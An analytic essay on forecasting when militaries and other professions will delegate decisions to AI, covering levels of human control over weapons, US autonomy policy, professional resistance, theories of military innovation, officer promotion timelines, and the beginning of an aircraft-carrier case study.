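# Forecasting when militaries and other professions will hand decisions to AI

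## What it means to hand a decision to AI, and why professions resist

Delegation means letting a machine's output settle a decision that a professional used to make. Military officers, judges, doctors and welfare caseworkers owe their standing to their judgment, and software now produces answers to many of the questions they decide. How soon a profession will allow delegation depends on how well the machines work and on careers, laws and habits that predate them. "AI adoption" is too vague to forecast, so a forecast has to start from particular decisions.

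### One decision at four levels

In August 2009 Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, through a twenty-seven-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Ramos (2026) recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement, the machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

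No machine took part in that decision. The snipers, the gunners and Ramos could each have stopped the error, but none of them did, because all the reports agreed. Human involvement therefore does not guarantee that such mistakes will be prevented.

Suppose the platoon has AI. At level 1, the AI advises. It might combine the sensor feeds and flag a contradiction between them, which Ramos grants could have changed the outcome. Everyone who could have stopped the error in 2009 still can, and the AI's warning would give them another reason to.

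At level 2 the machine recommends and a person approves. The software marks a spot on the ridge as hostile and proposes to engage it, but nothing happens until Ramos agrees. Ramos can still stop the error, but if the software drew on the same intercepts and sightings, its recommendation repeats the same mistake and isn't independent confirmation. People also tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong and they could have checked it, which is called automation bias.

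Level 3 reverses the default, so the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action. If Ramos does nothing, the weapon fires. Ramos can prevent the error only by noticing it in time, while under fire and attending to other things. Much therefore depends on the controls. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions off.

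At level 4, once someone has activated the machine, it finds and engages targets without further approval, and nobody on the ridge can call it back. The people who could have prevented the error did their work earlier: the engineers who tested the system, the senior officials who approved it before development and again before fielding, and the commander who chose where and for how long to release it. The directive also requires the weapon to break off or get operator input if it cannot complete an engagement within the limits set for it. This requirement would not have protected the two Rangers if their position lay inside those limits.

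The American vocabulary matches levels 2 to 4 fairly well. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) distinguishes weapons with a human "in the loop", who selects the targets, from those with a human "on the loop", who can watch and halt them, and those with a human "out of the loop". US policy bans none of the three. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the policy, though many people believe the rules require one. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

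Part of the trouble is that people assign a level to a weapon rather than to each decision. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from July 2026, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people. A pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to engage. Software could take over the flying entirely while the commander's decision stays at level 2. Conversely, software may choose the target for a missile that has no intelligence of its own, so CSIS argues that the directive should cover targeting software as well as the munitions it commands.

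Some decisions have no single decision-maker. *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, by four serving US officers (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026), describes "aggregation", in which people and a machine decide independently and a weighted vote determines the result. The weights set the level of delegation, which ranges from advice, if the machine's vote can never change the result, to handing over the decision, if the machine can outvote the staff.

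### Buying, using and delegating

A military can buy an AI system without using it, or use it without letting it make decisions. Yet forecasts often treat purchase as evidence of use, and use as evidence that the military lets the system decide.

The US Army's Shadow drone shows that buying a technology doesn't ensure its use. The Army equipped helicopter units with Shadows to work alongside its Apache attack helicopters. Steckler, who served as an officer in one of these units, reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that units began leaving the drones behind when they deployed to combat, because they had better sources of surveillance there. The Army kept spending, hundreds of millions of dollars in all, and was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing its end. Counting Shadows in inventories would have wrongly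 suggested that the Army had adopted them successfully.

Ukraine shows the difference between using AI and handing decisions to it. Few forces use drones more heavily. Ukraine launches roughly 9,000 a day by Steckler's figures, and many carry AI that recognises targets or keeps the drone on course when jamming cuts the radio link. But people still choose the targets, and every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025.

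Software has the same gap between access and use. Silver and colleagues observe that the Pentagon has spent billions of dollars on AI without integrating it widely, and they blame habits and organisation more than the technology. They add that a highly centralised hierarchy may keep AI in an advisory role even where the tools could do more. The number of licences or contracts is therefore a poor measure of delegation.

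### Formal and effective delegation

Delegation can be formal, where the rules let the machine decide, or de facto, where a person still signs off on the decision but no longer has the time or means to judge it.

A force can slide from approving software's proposals into effectively delegating the decisions to it, without changing a rule. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to check a proposed target properly, and the software proposes thirty an hour. The officer can check six, and the other twenty-four must either wait or be approved unchecked. With *n* proposals an hour and *t* minutes for each check, the share that one officer can properly judge is at most 60/(*nt*), here one fifth. Formally, all thirty are still human decisions at level 2. Witnesses raised this worry about fast targeting software, such as the Pentagon's Maven system, with Congress in September 2026. They said that human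 approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

To judge a decision, an officer needs access to the underlying images as well as enough time. Commanders have always approved things they could not check for themselves. Ramos was not looking through the snipers' scopes, but the snipers were. Effective delegation begins when nobody involved has weighed the evidence.

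Official definitions do not settle what counts as handing a decision to AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders US security agencies to adopt AI faster and requires systems to be controllable. It defines that as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A force could meet this requirement by reviewing strikes afterwards, even if nobody judged any of the targets beforehand.

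The opposite mismatch is also possible. Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attack, so the formal path to level 3 is comparatively easy for them. But a captain may still keep the automatic mode switched off.

Formal delegation is easy to date because rules carry dates. Effective delegation has to be inferred from weaker evidence, such as how long each approval takes, what the approver can see, and how often the approver rejects the machine's recommendation. A low rejection rate may mean that nobody is checking or that the machine is usually right, and only an independent count of the machine's errors can show which.

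### Where resistance comes from

Professional resistance is opposition from people whose skill, rank, responsibility or identity depends on making the decision themselves. In the military, it tends to follow the divisions between services and branches. A service is a main armed organisation of a state, such as its army or navy, with its own budget, schools and promotion system. A branch is a specialised community within a service, such as infantry, artillery or aviation, and officers usually spend most of their careers in one. Doctrine is the official guidance on how the force fights, taught in schools and used by staffs to plan. When new equipment arrives without doctrine, each unit has to work out for itself when to trust it. Steckler reports that this happened with Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap drones.

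The most familiar motive for resistance is fear of losing career value. CNAS's *Institutional Roadblocks to the Defense Department's Adoption of AI* (2020), a think-tank commentary, cites a 2019 finding by the research organisation RAND that staff feared losing their value to the organisation. Steckler gives an example from 2016, when Major General Michael Lundy, then head of the Army's aviation centre, rejected investing in more unmanned aircraft: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Lundy was talking about aircraft and budgets, but Steckler connects such choices to careers, noting that senior leaders would have to sideline the platforms on which they built theirs. That inference is reasonable, but forecasters will usually have to infer this motive because people seldom state it.

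Identity is a separate reason to resist, since a person may keep rank and pay and still lose the work that made them a pilot or a judge. When the Army moved Shadow drones into its helicopter units, an officer in the first squadron to deploy with them described the aim as moving drone operators towards "a gun pilot mentality". The aviators accepted the drones on condition that the operators became more like aviators. This kind of resistance can look like adoption from outside, because the equipment arrives even though the old way of fighting continues.

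Legal responsibility is another reason to resist. Under Directive 3000.09, the people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. NSPM-11 places accountability for AI use inside the military chain of command, as CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes. Congress may go further. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report a provision in the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. Ramos told the commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own. An officer who expects to have to take responsibility for a decision has good reason to want to make it. Such constraints can slow decisions considerably, even without AI. Pilots told Steckler that clearance to engage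 took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, a difference he links to how restrictive the setting was.

Finally, the professional may be right to doubt the machine. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen, a US warship captain delayed installing an AI-based software update, unsure about using the system in combat. Steckler, who heard the story from a defence official, reads it as a failure of doctrine and training. The delay was also a sensible response to missing information. Object-recognition models small enough to run on a drone perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

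A forecaster who treats this last kind of resistance as inertia will get the timing wrong. Good test results may well increase people's fear for their careers, because a machine that works is a greater threat to them than one that does not. But good results should also reduce doubt about reliability, so cutting tests to move faster can backfire. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent, and Steckler warns that gutting this capacity could discourage adoption.

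The motives take some care to tell apart, because a sound practical objection can look like a branch protecting its identity. A former operator told Steckler that infantry units considered the Shadow a "valued asset", while aviation units saw "just a liability". The aviators' complaint was largely correct. The infantry wanted a camera overhead, which the Shadow could provide, but the aviators needed an aircraft that could keep up with an Apache. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in winds that the helicopters handled.

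It helps to ask whether people with nothing to lose share a profession's objection, and what evidence would end it. Ramos's case against autonomous weapons gives a mixed answer to the second question. Ramos accepts that these weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. Someone merely guarding a role would be unlikely to concede that. But Ramos holds that the obstacle in close ground combat is judgment, and that more data or computing power will not remove it. If so, no test result would change that view, and a forecaster should expect such opposition to outlast the technical problem.

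### Three dates for every case

Comparing aircraft carriers with drones, or armies with hospitals, requires recording the same three dates for each case. One is the first convincing demonstration, when the new method did the real task, or a realistic version of it, well enough to persuade people outside the team that built it. Another is formal authorisation, when the responsible body allowed the method. The third is routine reliance, when ordinary units or offices began to plan on having it and would have struggled without it. Forecasting delegation largely means estimating the lags between these dates.

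The Army's pairing of helicopters and drones shows how the dates work, though it measures use rather than delegation, because the pilots still made the decisions. The demonstration was in Iraq in 2006. The colonel who commanded the aviation brigade there, who was not a neutral source, said that pairing raised the rate of successful missions from 80 per cent to as much as 95. The Army began putting Apaches and Shadows under one command in 2014, so the first lag was eight years. It never came to rely on the pairing routinely, and the programme ended in 2025.

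A case with no third date is still evidence, and leaving such cases out would make innovation look faster than it is, because only the successes would be counted. This case also shows how much depends on how the innovation is defined. The 2006 task force used both armed and unarmed drones and kept upgrading them, while the later programme relied on one ageing model, so the task force arguably demonstrated a different innovation from the one the programme used.

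As of late 2026, most of the newer AI in the US armed forces is at levels 1 and 2. Steckler describes it as largely narrow tools that help people process data, alongside drones that still need a good deal of piloting. Formal policy and command structures are changing, however. NSPM-11 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days of June 5. In September, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the plan for a new command, and on December 2, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the next steps towards it.

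## Theories of military innovation and what each predicts for AI

A forecaster who has collected the three dates for past cases still needs a reason to expect the next lag to resemble the earlier ones. Scholars of military innovation, meaning a major change in how a force fights rather than an improvement at its accepted tasks, have proposed several. Much of the debate still follows Adam Grissom's 2006 classification. As Griffin recounts in *Military Innovation Studies* (2017), Grissom found four schools, which trace change to relations between civilians and officers, rivalry between services, competition among the branches of one service, and culture. All four concentrate on the top of the organisation, and Grissom asked for more work on change that starts with units in the field. Other scholars study how innovations spread once they work. Few of these scholars were writing about AI, so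 a forecaster has to infer most of their predictions about it from the mechanisms they proposed.

### Civilian pressure and military careers

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Posen assumes that armed forces left alone keep their existing routines. In his account, a rising foreign threat alarms political leaders, who examine their forces closely, dislike what they find and intervene. Civilians seldom know enough to design a new way of fighting, so they rely on "mavericks", officers with unorthodox ideas whom they protect from hostile superiors. Haelig's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* (2017) classes this as top-down change, driven largely by civilian leaders.

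The early steps in that chain were visible in 2026, when the White House ordered the security agencies to adopt AI faster. Posen's theory implies that officers should come to rely on AI within a few years of such orders, without waiting for a new generation of generals. If there are many more such orders by 2031 but staffs still approve targets as they did in 2026, civilian pressure is a weaker cause of innovation than Posen thought.

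In *Winning the Next War* (1991), a study of mostly American cases, Rosen argues that military innovation originates within the service. In peacetime, respected senior officers notice a lasting change in the conditions of war and develop a new theory of victory, an account of how the next war will be won. They translate it into critical tasks, the things that units must now be able to do. Then they create a promotion pathway so that officers who master those tasks can reach senior rank. The whole process depends on this last step, because promotion determines who will later command.

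Rosen's best example of a failed innovation is the US Army under President Kennedy, who pressed it to prepare for counterinsurgency, the fight against guerrillas living among civilians. The Army complied on paper, but counterinsurgency service did little for an officer's career, and the new way of fighting did not take hold. Airmobility, the use of helicopters to carry troops into battle, also had civilian backing, in memos from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. But Generals James Gavin and Hamilton Howze had already explored the idea in map exercises and war games, and the Army had begun to create career paths for officers who practised it.

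Rosen argues that civilians cannot do this themselves because they do not control promotions. Civilians have more control over the most senior appointments. The president nominates American officers for three- and four-star posts and the Senate confirms them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Framework for Congressional Management of DOD General and Flag Officers* (2026) explains. A defence secretary who picked generals for their record with AI would be applying the civilian pressure in Posen's theory through the promotions in Rosen's, and the two theories would then predict much the same pace.

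Under Rosen's theory, the pace of AI adoption depends largely on whether a system is a reform or an innovation. Software that helps a staff do its present job faster is a reform, and the Army can adopt it without promoting a new kind of officer to general. A formation of uncrewed vehicles that finds and attacks targets by itself would be an innovation. It would change how a combat arm fights or create a new one, so its officers would need a promotion pathway. The theory therefore suggests that advisory and recommending software (levels 1 and 2) will spread through existing headquarters within years, while units built around levels 3 and 4 will take about a generation. An army that came to depend on such units while still promoting only officers from the traditional branches would be strong evidence against the theory.

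Scholars disagree about whether war speeds up military innovation. Haelig expects it to, because forces can test new methods immediately and casualties open posts to new people. Rosen finds wartime innovation slower than it looks, because a force has to decide what success means before it can tell whether a new method achieves it. American bombers could hit German factories in the Second World War, but analysts misjudged the importance of ball-bearing plants and were slow to recognize how much oil mattered. Targeting software raises the same difficulty, because the number of targets it proposes per hour is weak evidence of whether striking them helps win the war.

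Militaries sometimes buy a technology slowly because nobody yet knows what it is worth, rather than because they are resisting it. In such cases, Rosen favours building several prototypes and delaying mass purchase, as the United States did with guided missiles.

### Who changed British air defence?

Posen and Rosen disagree about why the Royal Air Force (RAF) was able to hold off the German air offensive of 1940, when ground controllers used radar and other warning to direct its fighters. Posen credits civilian ministers who, alarmed by Germany, pushed air defence on a service that preferred to prepare for bombing the enemy. Rosen replies that before civilians intervened in 1937, the RAF already had a doctrine for air defence and an organisation for command, communications and warning. When radar matured, the RAF could adopt it easily because its people already had a use for early warning.

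If the procedures existed before 1937, civilians did not originate them, and Rosen has the better case on where they came from. But air defence also needs fighters, and governments decide how much to spend on them and how soon. The two scholars are partly explaining different things, since Rosen's subject is how the RAF learned to direct its fighters and Posen's is why air defence got priority in time.

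The difference between causing a change and speeding it up matters less when forecasting a date. Suppose the RAF on its own would have had a working national system in 1943, and pressure from ministers brought that forward to 1939. Rosen could still call that pressure an accelerator, but without it Britain would have had no such system in the summer of 1940. A forecaster who left out politicians because they were accelerators would have predicted the system four years too late.

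The distinction matters more in branches that have not practised with the machine. Rosen's theory predicts that an order to delegate will work quickly in a branch that has practised and hardly at all in one that has not. Posen's predicts that a determined government with a few good mavericks should be able to get both to delegate. AI allows a fair comparison, because air-defence crews have worked with automatic modes for decades and infantry companies have not. If one directive loosened the requirement for human approval in both, and both changed their practice at about the same speed, that would favour Posen.

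### Rivalry, culture and improvisation

A service that fears losing money or missions to another service has a reason to change even without a foreign threat. Griffin traces this school of thought to Andrew Bacevich's book on the US Army between the Korean and Vietnam wars, and finds similar arguments in studies of American weapons programmes during the Cold War. When a new mission appears that no service clearly owns, each develops its own solution before a rival can claim the mission. According to Haelig, some scholars think this kind of competition meets fewer obstacles than competition inside a service, because the services have roughly equal influence, while a dominant branch within a service can suppress a challenger.

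Rivalry between the services should speed AI adoption most where it is unsettled which of them owns a mission, as may be the case for long-range strikes by uncrewed aircraft. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command offers a test. Giving the mission to a single command should ease the rivalry somewhat, so adoption within the services should slow. If adoption speeds up instead, rivalry was probably not driving it. Either way, rivalry affects whether the services buy AI more directly than whether they let it make decisions.

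Cultural theories start from the beliefs that members of a force share about what their work is and who does it properly. Elizabeth Kier, whom Haelig takes to represent this school, considers such beliefs the strongest influence on innovation. Griffin reports that Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff think a force can change when senior leaders reshape its culture, when an outside shock compels it to, or when it imitates other professional militaries.

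If culture decides how much armies delegate to AI, two armies with different cultures but the same enemy, budget and software should settle on different levels of delegation and stay there. Rapid convergence would count against the theory, but its defenders could explain it as imitation, so the theory can fit almost any outcome afterwards. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down beforehand which army they expect to delegate more, and what evidence about its culture supports that prediction.

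Research on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan filled much of the gap that Grissom had pointed out. Soldiers in combat changed their methods without waiting for doctrine, neighbouring units copied them, and headquarters sometimes made the practice official later. With AI, this route could reverse the usual order of the three dates, so that some units rely on a machine's decisions before anybody has authorised them to. Change from below suits software much better than new formations, because a lieutenant can install an application but can't create a brigade. If combat units with ready access to AI kept to the approved uses until the rules changed, the case for change from below would look weak.

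Griffin also gives reasons not to extrapolate from such changes. Sergio Catignani, who studied the British army in Afghanistan, showed that when units adapt well, the institution can face less pressure to learn. Nina Kollars studied "gun trucks", cargo vehicles that soldiers armed and armoured, and found that informal networks dealt well with the immediate problem but did not necessarily produce anything permanent. A brigade that lets software pick its targets at the front may go back to the old procedure when it returns home, so the useful evidence of routine reliance is what the brigade does two years later.

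### Money, reorganisation and skills

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), uses two factors to explain who can adopt an innovation after one force has shown that it works. Financial intensity is the money needed to buy or build the innovation. Organisational capital is a force's ability to make the changes in recruiting, training or operations that the innovation requires. When an innovation is expensive, only rich states adopt it, and others look for substitutes such as an alliance with a state that has it. Money helps less if the innovation requires major reorganisation, and rigid organisations then fall behind.

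Suicide bombing shows the second limit clearly, because it costs little and still spreads unevenly. Horowitz expected rigid groups to have more trouble adopting it, and used a group's age to measure rigidity. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international history and security, argue that size is a better measure. This disagreement also matters for forecasting armies, because a forecaster with no independent measure of organisational capital will infer it from whether a force adopted AI, then use it to explain the adoption.

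The theory predicts that an assistant that summarises reports should spread quickly to almost everyone, because it is cheap and fits into existing staffs. Drone units that replace crewed squadrons may also be cheap, but they change whom a service recruits and what it trains them to do, so large established forces should adopt them later than smaller and newer ones. Delegating decisions to Level 3 software is also demanding for the organisation, even if the licence costs next to nothing, because the officers who used to decide lose part of their job and the force has to rearrange responsibility around them. If old, rigid forces adopted autonomous units as early as flexible ones with similar budgets, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

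Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* (2023) that scholars have wrongly compared AI with fairly narrow inventions, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, when it is more like electricity. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, which means that it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and gives its full benefit only when people also change the equipment and practices around it. Such a technology takes a long time to affect armed forces, whether through its many small applications or through the greater productivity of the factories that supply them.

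The dates for electricity support this. Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphy in 1900. Navies used it in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, but the Royal Navy's global network was still patchy in 1914. The Royal Navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but it took until 1914 for half the battle fleet to have director firing, in which one position aims and fires a ship's guns together.

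Professional resistance caused part of the delay. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Ding and Dafoe give more weight to a shortage of skills. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Armies could buy dynamos but struggled to keep people who could install, adapt and repair electrical equipment wherever it might be useful.

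Ding and Dafoe test whether skills were the limit by comparing Britain with Russia, and electricity with submarines. Russia had a weak electrical industry and electrified its forces badly. At Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked telephones and people who could encrypt messages, and the Germans learned its marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Yet Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed only a small pool of specialists. General poverty or a backward military culture should have held back both technologies, so the contrast suggests that the breadth of the skill base mattered. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that this evidence covers a single general-purpose technology and mainly one pair of countries.

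American industry took about forty years to electrify after the key inventions. Ding and Dafoe count forty years from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and suggest that AI could take until around the 2050s to mature as a military technology. They doubt that anyone can yet foresee its main uses. They argue that a military needs access to many ordinary AI engineers who can adapt general models to particular jobs more than it needs a few star researchers.

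Horowitz has written that AI developed by commercial firms is likely to spread faster and could narrow the gaps between militaries. Ding and Dafoe answer that a military that owned one dynamo had not electrified. The two sides disagree about whether the delay lies in getting the technology or in adapting it. AI may be easier to adapt than electricity was, because it can write software and explain it to a beginner, and so may supply some of the skill whose scarcity slowed electrification. Ding and Dafoe themselves note some evidence that the delay has shortened from one general-purpose technology to the next. If AI relieves the shortage of engineers, the main limit left may be officers' reluctance to give up authority, which the radio operators also faced.

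The two theories also imply different sequences. Horowitz's theory implies that militaries should adopt software first and new kinds of unit later, because the units need more reorganisation. Ding and Dafoe's theory implies that an autonomous weapon with one narrow use is like the submarine, so a force with a small group of good specialists could field it early. Broad reliance on software across intelligence, logistics and command would take much longer. If a country with a thin civilian AI industry achieved this by the mid-2030s, their theory would have difficulty explaining it.

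### Agreement among Australian officers

Most of this literature assumes that militaries resist innovation. Neads, Farrell and Galbreath question that assumption in *Evolving towards military innovation*, a study of AI in Australian Army command and control, the work of planning, directing and supervising operations. In 2020 they interviewed 17 serving officers and one defence civil servant. Their views varied a good deal. One officer thought that linking many sensors to many weapons would be "a game changer". Others asked how they could trust software whose algorithms they did not understand, and one said that commanders were "even less comfortable if decisions are vested in machines".

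The researchers found that enthusiasts and sceptics were arguing from the same experience. The army was on its third attempt at digital command, a programme called LAND 200 that supplied radios, satellite links and software for tracking units on a map. Slow connections sometimes left friendly units' positions so out of date that the map misled people. At a major exercise in 2017, the commander insisted on using the software, but the headquarters staff could not get it to work usefully, so they used it to brief the commander and did their actual work without it.

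Both camps judged AI largely by whether it would repeat these past problems or fix them. They also shared an idea of how the army should fight. Most wanted faster operations, and official concepts presented AI as a way to revive mission command, in which subordinates are given an objective and choose how to achieve it. Early projects therefore extended what the army already had. For instance, it hired Microsoft to build a tool that transcribes spoken radio messages. Contact with the American and British armies, which had similar complaints about digital command, reinforced these views.

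On this view, officers work towards a consensus through discussion, and change comes in small steps, without a showdown. The study weakens the assumption that a profession will resist whatever is new, since much of the scepticism was about whether the army could deliver a working system. It is much weaker evidence about delegation, because officers can agree to make decisions faster while keeping every decision at level 2. The researchers chose people already involved in innovation, and the Australian Army's research centre helped to fund the work. The interviews also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, either of which might have changed people's minds.

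Forecasters can apply this account by looking at a force's last big software project. If the project worked, the account predicts that officers will accept AI sooner and let it move up the levels through small extensions of tools they already trust. If it failed, they are expected to hold back even from good systems. A survey that found no link between officers' experience of earlier systems and their willingness to use AI would weaken this account. A sudden move to level 3 would also weaken it, if leaders imposed the move on unwilling officers and it lasted.

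### Waiting for the Army's AI officers

Rosen's theory is easier to turn into a date than the others, because promotions follow a timetable. The US Army created a career field for AI and machine-learning officers, numbered 49B, on 31 October 2025, and announced it that December. DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025) reports that officers with at least a few years' service could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026, and that those selected were to move to the new field by 1 October. The Army did not say how many it wanted. They will receive graduate-level training and will build, deploy and maintain AI systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025).

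Suppose change has to wait until some of these officers are senior. Department of Defense (2014) guidelines for all the services put promotion to major at about 10 years' service, to lieutenant colonel at 16 and to colonel at 22, each give or take a year. An officer with *s* years' service in 2026 therefore becomes a colonel in about 2026 + (22 − *s*). The last column below assumes another four years to brigadier general, the lowest rank of general.

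| Officer joining in 2026 | Lieutenant colonel | Colonel | Brigadier general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain with 5 years' service | 2037 | 2043 | 2047 |
| Major with 11 years' service | 2031 | 2037 | 2041 |
| Lieutenant colonel with 17 years' service | already | 2031 | 2035 |

Most captains will not get that far. The same guidelines set promotion opportunity at 80 per cent for major, 70 for lieutenant colonel and 50 for colonel. Multiplying these gives 0.28, so roughly 28 of every 100 captains who stay in and compete each time would become colonels. If one colonel in twenty then became a general, which is only a guess, the field would need about 71 captains to produce one general on average.

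Vacancies for generals are also scarce. Congress caps the number of generals, and the Army had 279 on active duty in September 2025, including 134 brigadier generals. A general from the AI field will usually take a position that another branch wanted, which gives the older branches a reason to keep AI officers in junior technical roles.

A specialist who joins as a captain would thus become a general in the late 2040s, close to the date Ding and Dafoe estimate from the history of electricity. The two estimates rest on unrelated assumptions, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one. But AI adoption would be about that slow if either mechanism were the limiting factor.

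The Army could shorten the wait by promoting people faster. The U.S. Code generally requires three years in grade before a captain, a major or a lieutenant colonel can compete for the next rank. Someone promoted to captain in 2025 could in principle compete for colonel in 2034, nine years ahead of the guideline. Temporary promotions and promotion in order of merit, both covered by the 2014 instruction, could bring the wait closer to that minimum.

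It could also convert officers who are already senior, as the US Navy did between the wars by qualifying established officers as aviation observers. The bottom row of the table shows how much time that saves. But a lieutenant colonel who changes fields after 17 years brings less practice in the new work, and perhaps more loyalty to the old.

War can also remove officers who resist change. In the Second World War, the US Navy relieved submarine commanders who kept using cautious prewar methods, and Rosen credits their younger replacements with a disproportionate share of the submarine force's success. The recent wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had no similar effect. Haelig counts 1,752 American officer deaths from all causes in those operations between October 2001 and December 2014, far too few to renew the officer corps.

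Recruiting from outside looks like the quickest route, but the technology executives the Army has brought in this way are part-time advisers who may persuade generals but are not in line to replace them. In 2016, American law already allowed first appointments at ranks up to colonel, but the services mostly used senior entry for professionals such as doctors, lawyers and chaplains, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Officer Personnel Management*. Stitt (2023), testifying to Congress for the Army, said that a law passed in 2018 had opened direct commissioning to every branch. In June 2025 the Army made several technology executives lieutenant colonels in the reserve, and it commissioned a second group on 10 June 2026 (U.S. Army, *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*).

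The weakest part of the calculation is its premise that delegation depends on AI specialists becoming generals. Officers in the 49B field will build and run AI systems, but the decisions that the Army might delegate belong mostly to commanders in the infantry, artillery and aviation. An infantry general can hand targeting to software without having been an AI specialist, and an ambitious infantry major will learn to work that way if it helps to win promotion. A better test of Rosen's mechanism is therefore whether promotion boards start to favour officers who have commanded units that depend heavily on AI. Promotion lists could show this by the early 2030s, long before any captain from the first 49B intake becomes a general.

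### Signs that would count against each theory

The paces and dates below are inferences from each mechanism, except for the 2050s, which Ding and Dafoe propose themselves.

| Theory | Driver | Predicted pace for AI | Disconfirming sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian intervention (Posen) | Foreign threat alarms political leaders, who overrule the service | Reliance within about five years of firm orders | Orders multiply, but staffs approve targets in 2031 as they did in 2026 |
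| Promotion pathway (Rosen) | Senior officers adopt a new theory of victory and promote those who practise it | Years for software that speeds up existing tasks; 15 to 20 years or more for new kinds of unit | An army depends on autonomous units but promotes only from the traditional branches |
| Rivalry between services | Fear of losing missions and money to another service | Fast purchases where no service owns the mission; delegation less certain | Adoption speeds up after one command takes over the mission |
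| Organisational culture | Shared beliefs about proper military work | Lasting differences between similar forces, unless leaders, a shock or imitation change them | Forces with different cultures, which forecasters described beforehand, settle on the same level at the same time |
| Change from below | Units in combat improvise and copy one another | Months for software in wartime, with a high risk of relapse; little effect on new formations | Combat units with access to AI keep to approved uses until the rules change |
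| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Money and the ability to reorganise | Quick for cheap advisory software; slow for autonomous units in large, rigid forces | Rigid forces adopt autonomous units as early as flexible ones with similar budgets |
| General-purpose technology (Ding and Dafoe) | A broad base of civilian skills and industry | Narrow weapons early; broad reliance possibly not until the 2050s | A country with a thin AI industry relies on AI across its forces by the mid-2030s |
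| Gradual consensus (Neads and colleagues) | Professional debate rooted in experience of earlier systems | Steady small steps, faster where the last digital system worked | Experience of earlier systems has no bearing on officers' willingness to use AI |

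## Aircraft carriers in three navies, 1918 to 1944

Naval aviators once faced the same wait for senior rank that the Army's AI officers face now. In 1918 the battleship, an armoured ship with very large guns, was the centre of every major fleet, and most ambitious naval officers made their careers in them. By 1944 American carrier groups were attacking fleets and island bases far beyond the range of any gun, and battleships protected the carriers with anti-aircraft fire.

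The case is useful for testing theories because the British, American and Japanese navies had much the same technology. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), writes that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but expected its planes to report where battleships' shells fell. The Japanese and American navies made it a mobile airfield. Mayer (2019), in *Incubate Innovation*, traces the first American carrier plans to Stanley Goodall, a British naval engineer on loan to the Americans from 1917. Testing theories therefore means dating the new way of fighting, in which several carriers strike together without waiting for the battleships.

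### War games and an experimental ship

American officers practised carrier warfare in games before they had a carrier. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) credits the idea of attacking with ship-borne planes to Lieutenant Commander Henry Mustin, who was describing it by 1917. In the early 1920s the Naval War College explored such ideas in war games, and its staff corresponded with aviators to keep the rules close to what planes could do.

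The games showed that while a battleship can keep firing, a carrier strikes in pulses, because its planes have to take off, attack, return and rearm. Its power therefore depends on how many planes it can get into the air at once. It also helps to strike first and to aim at the enemy's carriers, since a carrier with a wrecked deck can't launch planes to strike back.

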